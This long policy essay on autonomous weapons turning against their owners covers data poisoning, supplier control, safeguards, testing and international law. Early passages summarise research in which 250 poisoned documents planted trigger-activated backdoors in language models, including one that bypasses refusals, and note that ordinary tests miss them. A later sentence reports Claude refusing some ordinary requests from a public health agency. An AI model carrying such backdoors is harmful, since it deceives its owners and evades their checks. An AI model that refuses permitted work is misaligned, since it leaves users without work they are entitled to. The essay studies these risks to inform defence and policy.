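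In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large amount of good data stops a few bad examples from affecting a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

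The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The models behaved normally without the trigger or with a similar phrase, so an ordinary test could easily miss the backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor, but slowly, and the rate varied in ways the researchers could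 not explain.

The experiments used language models, and the main one taught them to produce nonsense, which is very different from making a drone spare an enemy tank. They do not show that 250 photographs could corrupt a targeting system. The attacker also has to get at the training data, which can be cheap when the data are public. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images. Armies can keep their own data secret, but Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate.

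An enemy can poison the training data of a weapon that learns in the field without breaking into any system, because the data come from the battlefield, where the enemy controls half of the vehicles. Ukraine's protected platform for combat footage can prevent theft, but it cannot stop Russian crews from behaving deceptively on camera. Nobody has shown that the effect of poisoning such weapons depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. If the finding does carry over, collecting more honest data would not weaken the deception.

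Investigators can replay an attack through the last approved software to help tell a change of sides from an ordinary error, but poisoning makes this test less reliable. If the poisoned data went in before approval, that version would make the same choice, and the investigators would conclude that the weapon had an ordinary fault from the start. To find the real cause, they would need a record of where the training data came from.

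Corrupted components raise similar problems. A compromised radio chip could let in an enemy's commands, and a tampered camera processor could hide certain vehicles. This kind of sabotage works largely regardless of what the model has learned. The US Congress gave the Pentagon special powers against such sabotage in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In 2026 the Pentagon used it against an American company.

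### When the supplier keeps some control

A supplier does not need to break into a weapon's software, because it wrote the software and may go on updating it. Peng Wei and Wesley Shu set out the resulting problem in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over six things:

- which of a model's outputs may inform which military actions
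- which model handles a task, and what replaces it if it fails
- which version runs, and when it changes
- when the system refuses a request or refers it to someone senior
- what the system records, and who can inspect the records
- who gives final approval, above all for lethal action

A commercial supplier can weaken this authority without giving an order or having bad intentions. It can build restrictions into the model or the contract, change what the model recommends through an update, threaten to withdraw the service, or keep the records that would explain why the model refused a request. Wei and Shu add that officers can gradually get used to a product's limits and begin to plan around them. Most importantly, they argue that an officer who approves every strike may still lack real control if the supplier's model has already determined which options the officer sees.

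One paper proposes that the state own the software layer that assigns tasks, applies restrictions, keeps records and authorises action, so that it can swap one company's model for another's. A state could test its position by asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. The argument is useful, but the paper reports no experiment to test it, and it promotes its authors' own framework, whose workings they keep secret. The design also has a gap, because a state-owned layer can block a model's recommendation but cannot make the model give an answer it has been trained to refuse. Swapping models helps only if another supplier offers a comparable one without the same restriction.

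Their main example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February and March 2026 the government cut ties with the company and declared it a risk to the military supply chain.

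Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, justified the decision in a memo, fearing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this fear in the government's records. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon was using the model, so it could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism.

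In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's answer to the argument that Anthropic has no remote off switch. The majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product.

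On the technical question, the two courts were largely describing different moments. The company cannot reach the copy of the model that the Pentagon already has, much as it could not reach a locked model in a drone. It can still reach the next version, which an army will need if it wants to keep up with its enemies. The Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before they approve it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had not explained why this was insufficient. One possible reason, suggested by the poisoning experiments, is that a test can miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger. But tests could miss such behaviour in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

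The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it in October, and Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic defended its limits partly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He presented this as knowledge of how the company's models fail, not as a judgement on military operations. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and said that abandoning the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. Seventeen former national security officials later supported the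 company in court. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026), they argued that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with America's commitment to use military AI lawfully.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, replied in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's board.

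Dividing control of a weapon between an army and its supplier is less dangerous when the supplier's limits are written into the contract, because the army knows them in advance and can buy something else. The danger is greater if officers need the company's permission during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed something close to this, in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

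Limits can also take effect through a model's training, without anyone making a decision at the time. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar delay in an air defence battery could be fatal.

A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated it, could send out an update that changes any part of a weapon's allegiance. This is a greater danger than a weapon that will not fire, or that stops working because its supplier has withdrawn, since such a weapon has failed its owner but has not changed sides. A weapon that learns on board needs fewer updates from the company, but if the company collects the field data and does the retraining, every round of learning goes through the company. The problem is worse for foreign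 buyers when the seller keeps access to what it has sold.

### A thousand soldiers and a thousand drones

Human soldiers also change sides, so are machines any worse? Suppose an army has 1,000 soldiers, and each defects independently with probability 0.001. The expected number of defectors is one. The chance that nobody defects is 37%, the chance that ten or more do is about one in nine million, and the chance that all of them do is 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

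Now suppose the army has 1,000 drones that share one model, and the model has a 0.1% chance of changing sides. The expected loss is again one drone, but the army has a 99.9% chance of losing none and a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000.

| | 1,000 independent soldiers | 1,000 drones, one model | 1,000 drones, ten independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 63% | 0.1% | 1% |
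| Chance of losing 100 or more | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% | 10⁻³⁰ |

An army can absorb one soldier's defection and learn from it that something is wrong. It may not survive losing its whole fleet of weapons, which could happen without any warning. Two forces with the same average risk can therefore present very different dangers.

The comparison understates the risk of soldiers turning together, because real soldiers share grievances and commanders, and whole units have mutinied. If half of each soldier's risk came from a mutiny that would take everyone, the chance of losing all 1,000 would be one in 2,000, half the figure for the drones. Drones that share a model also may not all turn together. A backdoor affects only those that meet the trigger, and a stolen key may give access to only the drones from one depot.

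The assumption that both probabilities are equal is also doubtful. An enemy who wants to recruit 1,000 soldiers has to persuade them one at a time, and any of them might report the attempt. An enemy who corrupts one model gets 1,000 drones for the same effort, so it is worth spending far more on the attack. The owner has a similar advantage in defence, because all the testing can go into a single model.

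Dividing the fleet among ten models, as in the last column, makes a loss ten times as likely and a tenth as large, but only if the models are independent. Souly and colleagues found that the same small number of poisoned documents corrupted models of every size they tried, so ten different models trained on the same poisoned data might all have the same backdoor. Drones that learn separately in the field would come to differ, making them less likely to change sides together, though each would have its own risk of doing so. If they pool what they learn every night, as an army in a hurry would want, they lose that protection.

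## How a weapon can be kept under its own state's command

A state that wants to keep control of its weapons has to guard against faulty learning, stolen keys, poisoned data and unapproved updates. No single safeguard deals with all of these. Some work while engineers are building the weapon, others when it receives an order, and a few only after something has gone wrong.

### Locking the model

The simplest protection against both bad lessons and forgetting is to lock the model. This takes more than switching off the learning, because somebody could switch it on again or load a different model. To prevent this, engineers can compute a hash of the approved parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and sign it with a secret key that never leaves the base. Each time the weapon starts up, it computes the hash of its model and arms only if this matches the signed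 one. The weapon needs only a public key to check the signature, so a captor who dismantles it won't find the secret key needed to approve another model.

Someone can still try to replace the chip that does the checking. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, therefore requires "anti-tamper mechanisms", but lets developers decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

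The lock has to cover the weapon's stored data as well as its parameters. Suppose a drone keeps a list of vehicles that have attacked its side and treats anything similar as hostile. Its behaviour will change from day to day even though every parameter stays the same. If an army wants the behaviour that its testers examined, it has to freeze or wipe the stored data.

A lock preserves whatever was in the model when the engineers applied it, including a backdoor from poisoned data. It also does not stop an enemy who has the right key from giving the drone orders.

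### Retraining in approved batches

Armies that lock their models can still retrain them at base. Analysts remove doubtful data from the field recordings, and an official signs the new version only after it passes its tests. The army might load it into ten drones first and keep the old version in case it has to switch back.

The main advantage over learning in the field is that a person can check the training data before the weapon learns from it. An analyst who knows that the enemy has captured a dozen of the army's trucks can label them correctly in the data or leave them out. But analysts can also miss a deception, and any mistake they make reaches the whole fleet.

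American policy already provides for weapons to change in this way. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and before the weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A saboteur could also use this feature, so the signature check matters most in weapons that are easy to update.

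Signatures also limit what a supplier can do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract gives the government a remedy after a breach, while a weapon that accepts only versions signed by the army will not load an unapproved update. It will still load a signed version if the army missed a hidden flaw in it.

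### Limits that learning cannot alter

Some armies may want a weapon to learn in service, but only within limits. In one possible design, the learning model proposes an attack, and a separate program that learning cannot change allows or blocks it. The program might allow attacks only on vehicles inside a set rectangle on the map, and only in the first two hours after launch.

Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it limited only the time. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, also suggests limits on the types of target and the situations in which units may use such weapons. He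 would leave most restrictions to a checklist for each mission, because sweeping rules could make the weapons hard to use.

Fixed limits reduce the harm a weapon can do if it changes sides, but they do not prevent it from changing sides. If the drone that attacked its launch truck had been barred from striking within five kilometres of the launch site, that truck would have survived. The drone could still have attacked the army's other trucks farther forward.

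A limit is also only as reliable as the information it depends on. A weapon's internal clock is hard to tamper with from outside. Its position is easier to falsify, and an enemy could use false satellite signals to shift the permitted area over a friendly town. Limits on the type of target are the weakest if the learning model decides what counts as a hostile truck, because each lesson then changes what the limit allows. These limits are reliable only if a separate, locked model checks the target.

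An absolute ban also has a drawback. In the example of the two features, a rule against attacking any vehicle with the friendly signal would have protected the friendly crew in the captured vehicle, whatever the software had learned, but it would also have protected every enemy crew able to fake the signal.

### Authenticated commands

A weapon can check its orders much as it checks its model. The sender attaches a code computed from the order and a secret key, and the weapon ignores any order whose code is wrong. Each order also carries a higher number than the one before it, so an enemy who records a genuine order cannot reuse it later.

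How the army manages its keys determines how much an enemy gains by capturing one drone. If the whole fleet shares a secret key, a captor who extracts it can command every drone, but if each drone has its own key, he can command only the one he captured. With digital signatures, the drone holds no secret that he could use to forge an order. He might still load new keys into captured drones, as the enemy did with those stored at the overrun control station. To prevent this, the drones would have to reject any new key unless a second authority, somewhere else, had also signed it.

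Authentication does not control what a weapon learns, and it cannot get an order through jamming. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's drones share, because electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut it.

### Records of every change

Records help an army discover that a weapon has changed sides, though they don't prevent it. A useful log contains the orders the weapon received, the sensor data behind each attack and the feedback behind each adjustment. It need not contain every version of a self-learning weapon's software, because engineers can recalculate the parameters as they stood at any moment from the starting version, all the feedback in order and a record of any random choices made in training. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can delete an entry undetected.

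A small drone that explodes on impact could transmit a summary of its log just before the strike, but the jamming that makes autonomy attractive may also block the transmission.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft defence bill the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The bill would also set up a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Deveraux proposes a similar system, modelled on the way the Pentagon manages aviation safety. Pooling reports would help most with gradual changes, because a single attack on a friendly truck looks like an accident, but six by drones with the same software would make investigators suspicious.

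### Switching the weapon off

If the other safeguards fail, somebody has to stop the weapon. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a weapon's functions. A stop order helps only if a person notices the problem and the order reaches the weapon. It will not reach a drone that has learned to fly through valleys where hills block the signal.

Alternatively, the weapon could have a permission that expires. It might need a signed renewal every 30 minutes and disarm itself if none arrives. The weapon would still be autonomous, because the operator would not approve individual strikes. But long periods out of contact would no longer raise its score. A captor who cannot sign renewals would have a working weapon for half an hour at most.

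However, an enemy could disarm the whole fleet by jamming the renewal signals. An expiry time set at launch avoids this because the weapon needs no signal, but a drone that has turned on its own side then keeps flying until the time is up. A 40-minute limit may be acceptable for a small drone, but it would make a weapon designed to patrol for weeks useless.

Landmines provide a precedent for weapons that neutralise themselves. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup in case this fails, such as a battery that runs down, so that with both mechanisms no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A similar standard for autonomous weapons could specify how many may remain armed after their permission expires.

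Whoever controls the off switch can disarm the army, which is a good reason for the White House to forbid suppliers from having one. An enemy who steals the key that signs the stop orders can disarm the army too.

### The weapons review

Lawyers should examine the weapon before any of these safeguards is tested in combat. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this review itself. It does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

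Lawyers reviewing a rifle mostly need to know what the bullet does. With an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how often it misidentifies things and under what conditions, so their conclusion depends on test results. This legal review does not test allegiance. A drone that always spares civilians but has started to attack its own army's trucks might raise few of the questions the lawyers are there to answer. The review does help indirectly, because a state that cannot predict what its weapon will attack will also struggle to show that the weapon can be used lawfully.

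Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, and lawyers disagree about when learning makes an existing weapon new. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews, a weapon that a state modifies after it has passed review counts as new. On a strict reading, every change to the parameters that affect targeting is such a modification. A drone that adjusts these parameters after each flight would then need a review each time, which in practice would rule out learning in the field.

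In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires fresh approval from senior officials for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved, so that it falls outside the scope of that approval. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential" because the 2012 version gave no such guidance. This threshold suits planned software releases better than a weapon that changes in small steps. At the lower learning rate in the earlier example, no single faked signal changed the drone's software much, but eight in a row made it attack a friendly crew. The threshold can catch this kind of change only if someone compares the weapon with the version that the officials approved rather than the previous day's version.

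Lawyers could also review the learning process and its fixed limits once, and treat the weapon as approved as long as it stays within those limits. This works if the limits are narrow enough for testers to examine the worst behaviour they permit. If the weapon may learn to recognise new kinds of target, the lawyers would be approving behaviour that nobody has seen.

### What American and British rules require

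The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must also approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. Scharre notes that the 2012 version exempted these only if people stationed beside them could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition.

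After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Department of Defense requires "any further changes to the system" to go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for operating states they have not seen before and test each one. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

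The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in service. Taken literally, "any further changes" includes every adjustment a drone makes overnight, but the Pentagon's operational test office decides how much testing each change needs. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Scharre reads the 2023 wording as allowing any one of the reviewing officials to request a waiver. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where the old one required the services to "ensure" that it worked as intended. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the dangers, and Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) stressed that it does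 not forbid any such weapon. The Pentagon has repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023), so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials have ever considered a self-learning one.

These rules may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review of it. The deadline passed in early September. The government had not published a new version by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report that relays the Washington Post. The same report says American and Russian diplomats removed from a United Nations text a requirement that AI weapons be "predictable" and "reliable".

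CSIS wants the new version to treat software that assigns targets to many drones as a weapon in its own right. This makes sense because an update to such software could redirect a whole fleet without changing any of the drones. Just Security, a law and policy journal, is more cautious and argues that the directive's definitions need tightening but not a complete overhaul.

Congress might write some of the rules into law. The Senate committee's bill would codify the existing review process and require ways for operators to intervene, stop a weapon or take manual control. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate text will reach final passage. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on design and safety requirements, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

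Britain has ratified the protocol, so Article 36 binds it, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its reviews. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain's November 2024 policy on military AI calls for "appropriate human oversight". The American directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. Neither phrase specifies how much a model may change before it must be tested again.

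### How much testing can prove

Even a generous budget would not let testers prove that a weapon is safe. If a weapon fails in a fraction p of its encounters, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can estimate the highest plausible value of p by setting this chance equal to 0.05, the usual threshold, and solving for p. The result is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the weapon fails less than once in 100 encounters.

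| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 82 years |

If the weapon fails once during testing, the testers need more trials, about 47,000 in all, to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, 1,000 drones that each meet ten friendly vehicles a day would attack one friendly vehicle a day on average.

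The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. A thousand recordings of the same truck on the same road provide much less evidence than a thousand different encounters. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but it repeats any error in the simulator. An enemy will also look for the conditions that the testers left out. For example, 30,000 clean trials without a particular painted marking provide no evidence about whether that marking triggers a backdoor in the drone.

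A further problem with a self-learning weapon is that test results apply only to the version tested. In the example of the faked signal, a single update with a high learning rate made the drone attack a friendly crew. The 30,000 trials that the old version passed would not have revealed this. A drone that changes every night would need another 30,000 trials after each change.

An army that retrains locked models at base can feasibly check each new version. Engineers can run the old and new versions on 30,000 varied recordings, which takes a little over eight hours at one recording a second. If the two versions make the same decision every time, they probably differ in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar encounters, so most of the confidence in the old version carries over to the new one. If they differ in 40 cases, people can quickly review all 40.

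Engineers should also compare each release with the last version that went through full testing, because small changes can add up. If each release differs from the one before in just under 1 in 10,000 encounters, the tenth could differ from the original in almost 1 in 1,000. Engineers can use recordings to check what a drone would have done about the vehicles in front of it, but not whether it would have learned to fly down a different valley.

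### The military case for learning in the field

The strongest argument against locking a weapon is that an enemy who studies one copy and finds a camouflage pattern that fools it can paint that pattern on every truck he owns. A weapon that learns in the field might learn to recognize the disguised trucks after a few encounters. If its owner does not let it adapt, soldiers may die because their drones keep missing the same target.

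CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. The paper is not entirely consistent about Russia's progress, since it describes the V2U drone as fully autonomous but also concludes that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish. The learning it describes seems to be done mainly by engineers, who study what happened and improve the next drone. It recommends that American forces experiment with autonomy in training and exercises, which they could do entirely with locked models.

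How much an army would lose by retraining its drones only between missions depends on how fast the enemy changes its methods. Suppose a drone that learns on board takes half a day to cope with a new trick. An army that releases a new version every week waits an average of three and a half days for the next round and needs two more to train and test the new version, for a total of five and a half days. An army with daily releases and overnight testing needs about one day. The table shows what share of the time the drones can cope with the enemy's latest trick.

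| | New trick every 90 days | New trick every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on board | 99% | 95% |
| Daily releases | 99% | 90% |
| Weekly releases | 94% | 45% |

These figures are invented, and they favour on-board learning by assuming that the weapon always learns the right lesson, but they show why both sides can sound convincing. If battlefield technology changes every few months, as reports from Ukraine suggest, weekly releases capture nearly all the benefit. If the enemy repaints its vehicles every ten days, weekly releases lose more than half of it, but daily releases recover most of the loss. No public trial seems to have compared the two approaches with real weapons.

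Dividing the fleet among several locked models would also make it harder for an enemy to study, since camouflage that fools one model might not fool another. But each model would need its own trials.

A drone that explodes on its first strike gains little from learning on board, because it won't fly again and its replacement can take off with the newest software from base. A weapon that stays out for weeks where no update can reach it, such as an armed underwater vehicle, gains more from learning in the field. But its owner would also be slow to notice that it had changed, and could not count on a stop order reaching it.

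## Whether international law forbids weapons that keep learning

An army may use a self-learning weapon only if international law allows it, however useful learning in the field may be. No treaty on the conduct of war mentions machine learning, so the weapon's legality depends on general rules that states developed for other weapons.

### The argument that these weapons are indiscriminate

The most relevant rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that their users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as international humanitarian law requires. The ban is part of customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. It therefore also binds states that have signed none of the relevant treaties. A separate rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A gun crew that shells a town without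 aiming breaks that rule, even though the gun is a lawful weapon.

The ICRC argues that a weapon whose functioning can change after activation may be indiscriminate by nature. To direct a weapon at a military objective, the user has to know roughly what it will strike. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, and so has to predict how the weapon will respond to what it encounters. If its responses change during the attack in ways nobody foresaw, the prediction fails and the user no longer controls what it strikes. The ICRC considers the use of a weapon that its user cannot understand, predict or explain "tantamount to blind firing".

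The argument is more convincing for some kinds of learning than for others. In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. By then, that person must have judged whether every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it is active, would be lawful. A commander who launches a weapon that learns in flight would have to foresee what it will learn as well as what it will encounter.

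The drone that attacked its launch truck is a less clear case, because it adjusted itself between flights, a person reactivated it the next morning, and it did not change after the attack began. The commander still could not predict its behaviour, since nobody had tested that morning's version. But the army could in principle have tested it overnight, which would have been impossible if the drone had changed in mid-flight.

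### The argument that only some uses are unlawful

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets a higher bar for banning a weapon outright, treating it as inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could use it in accordance with the rules that protect civilians. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that their use would generally be contrary to the law of war, but could not conclude with certainty that it would be unlawful in every case. If the court could not declare every use of nuclear weapons unlawful, it is hard to see how every drone that adjusts its own software could be unlawful.

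A hypothetical example shows why the place of use matters so much. Suppose tests show that a locked drone attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets. If the same drone were allowed to learn in the field for a month, it might then attack one in 10,000 or one in 20, and its commander would not know which. Over a road that carries 200 civilian vehicles a day, the locked drone would attack fewer than one every five days on average, while the self-learning drone might attack one every 50 days or ten every day. Over a stretch of ocean where only warships sail, neither drone would attack any civilians.

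A commander who uses the self-learning drone over the road cannot meaningfully limit its effects, even if it has probably improved. Over the ocean, its unpredictability is harmless to civilians, so it has at least one lawful use. That seems to be enough to save it from a complete ban under the American test. The ICRC, however, requires a weapon to be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A drone built for roads would fail this test even if someone could also fly it harmlessly at sea. A weapon built for the open ocean, with fixed limits that keep it there, might pass both tests.

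Existing law therefore does not prohibit learning in itself. It probably does prohibit a weapon that learns without fixed limits and is meant for places where civilians live, but a state that wanted such a weapon would dispute this, and no court has ruled on it. Judging by the history of landmines, the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons may not be enough. A mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, yet governments did not treat the ban as settling the matter. They restricted anti-personnel mines by treaty and later negotiated another treaty to prohibit them. The ICRC wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, partly to make clear what it believes existing law already requires.

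### Why the ban does not protect the weapon's owner

The ban on indiscriminate weapons protects civilians and does not directly address which side a weapon attacks. A drone that has learned to attack only its owner's military trucks may still distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly. Its target profile for a military truck fits the trucks of both armies.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary". Many of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, and on a literal reading, a drone that hits its own army's truck has not carried one out. The rules on attacks were not written to protect an army from its own equipment, though the victims may have claims under their own country's law.

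A takeover raises the same problem. If the enemy captures a drone, loads a new key and uses the drone against soldiers of the army that built it, that is an ordinary act of war. International humanitarian law gives both sides the same rights and duties in combat, whoever started the war, so it would be strange if that law required a captured weapon to work only for its first owner.

As with the weapons review, the law can still affect loyalty indirectly. An army that limits or tests its drone's learning for the sake of civilians may also notice when the drone starts to misidentify friendly trucks.

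### Proposals that deal with learning

The ICRC has proposed a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, their area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them. A person would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

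This proposal does not mention loyalty, but it would have banned some of the weapons in the earlier examples. The depot robot that fired on a friendly patrol would have been unlawful from the start because it was built to shoot people. The self-learning drone would have been unlawful if its learning made its effects too unpredictable. It is still unsettled how much unpredictability is too much, and a weapon that learned slowly within narrow limits might be acceptable.

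China has proposed a much narrower category. Its 2018 position paper gave five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- They carry enough force to kill.
- No human being intervenes while they carry out the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They evolve, meaning that they learn by interacting with their surroundings and expand their functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

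In a 2022 paper, China used almost the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and added an acceptable category for weapons that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If so, a self-learning weapon with an off switch falls outside that category, however much it has learned. The fifth characteristic also concerns new capabilities. A drone that reclassifies its owner's trucks as hostile could already recognise and destroy trucks, so it has arguably changed its target without gaining a new capability.

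Few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, so a ban on China's terms would require them to give up very little. But China is unusual among the major military powers in naming learning as part of what makes a weapon unacceptable.

The United States, Britain, Japan and several allies took a different approach in draft articles they submitted to the UN talks in 2023. These would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians or cause them excessive harm, and weapons designed for attacks for which the human command using them would not be responsible. None of these prohibitions depends on whether the weapon learns. The last comes closest to addressing allegiance, since a weapon that follows nobody's orders is in some sense outside human command. But it applies only to what a weapon is designed to do, and a weapon that turned on its owner would not have been designed to do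 so.

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in the same year, does mention self-learning systems. It calls on states to make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features do not degrade as these systems change, which implies that armies may use weapons that keep learning. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It also does not specify whether the ability to recognise friendly forces is a critical safety feature. An army would probably consider it one, but a drone's engineers might be monitoring only its ability to recognise ambulances.

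### What the UN talks have produced

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

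The group's best-known early result is the set of eleven guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019. These principles, mentioned earlier, affirm that humans must remain responsible for using such weapons and that international humanitarian law applies fully. None of them covers learning. One asks only that states developing or acquiring such weapons consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorists might obtain them. Even so, it deals more directly than most later proposals with some of the ways an enemy could take over a weapon.

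In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a text and kept revising it. Under the December 2025 version, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The draft named real-time machine learning as one way such a change might happen.

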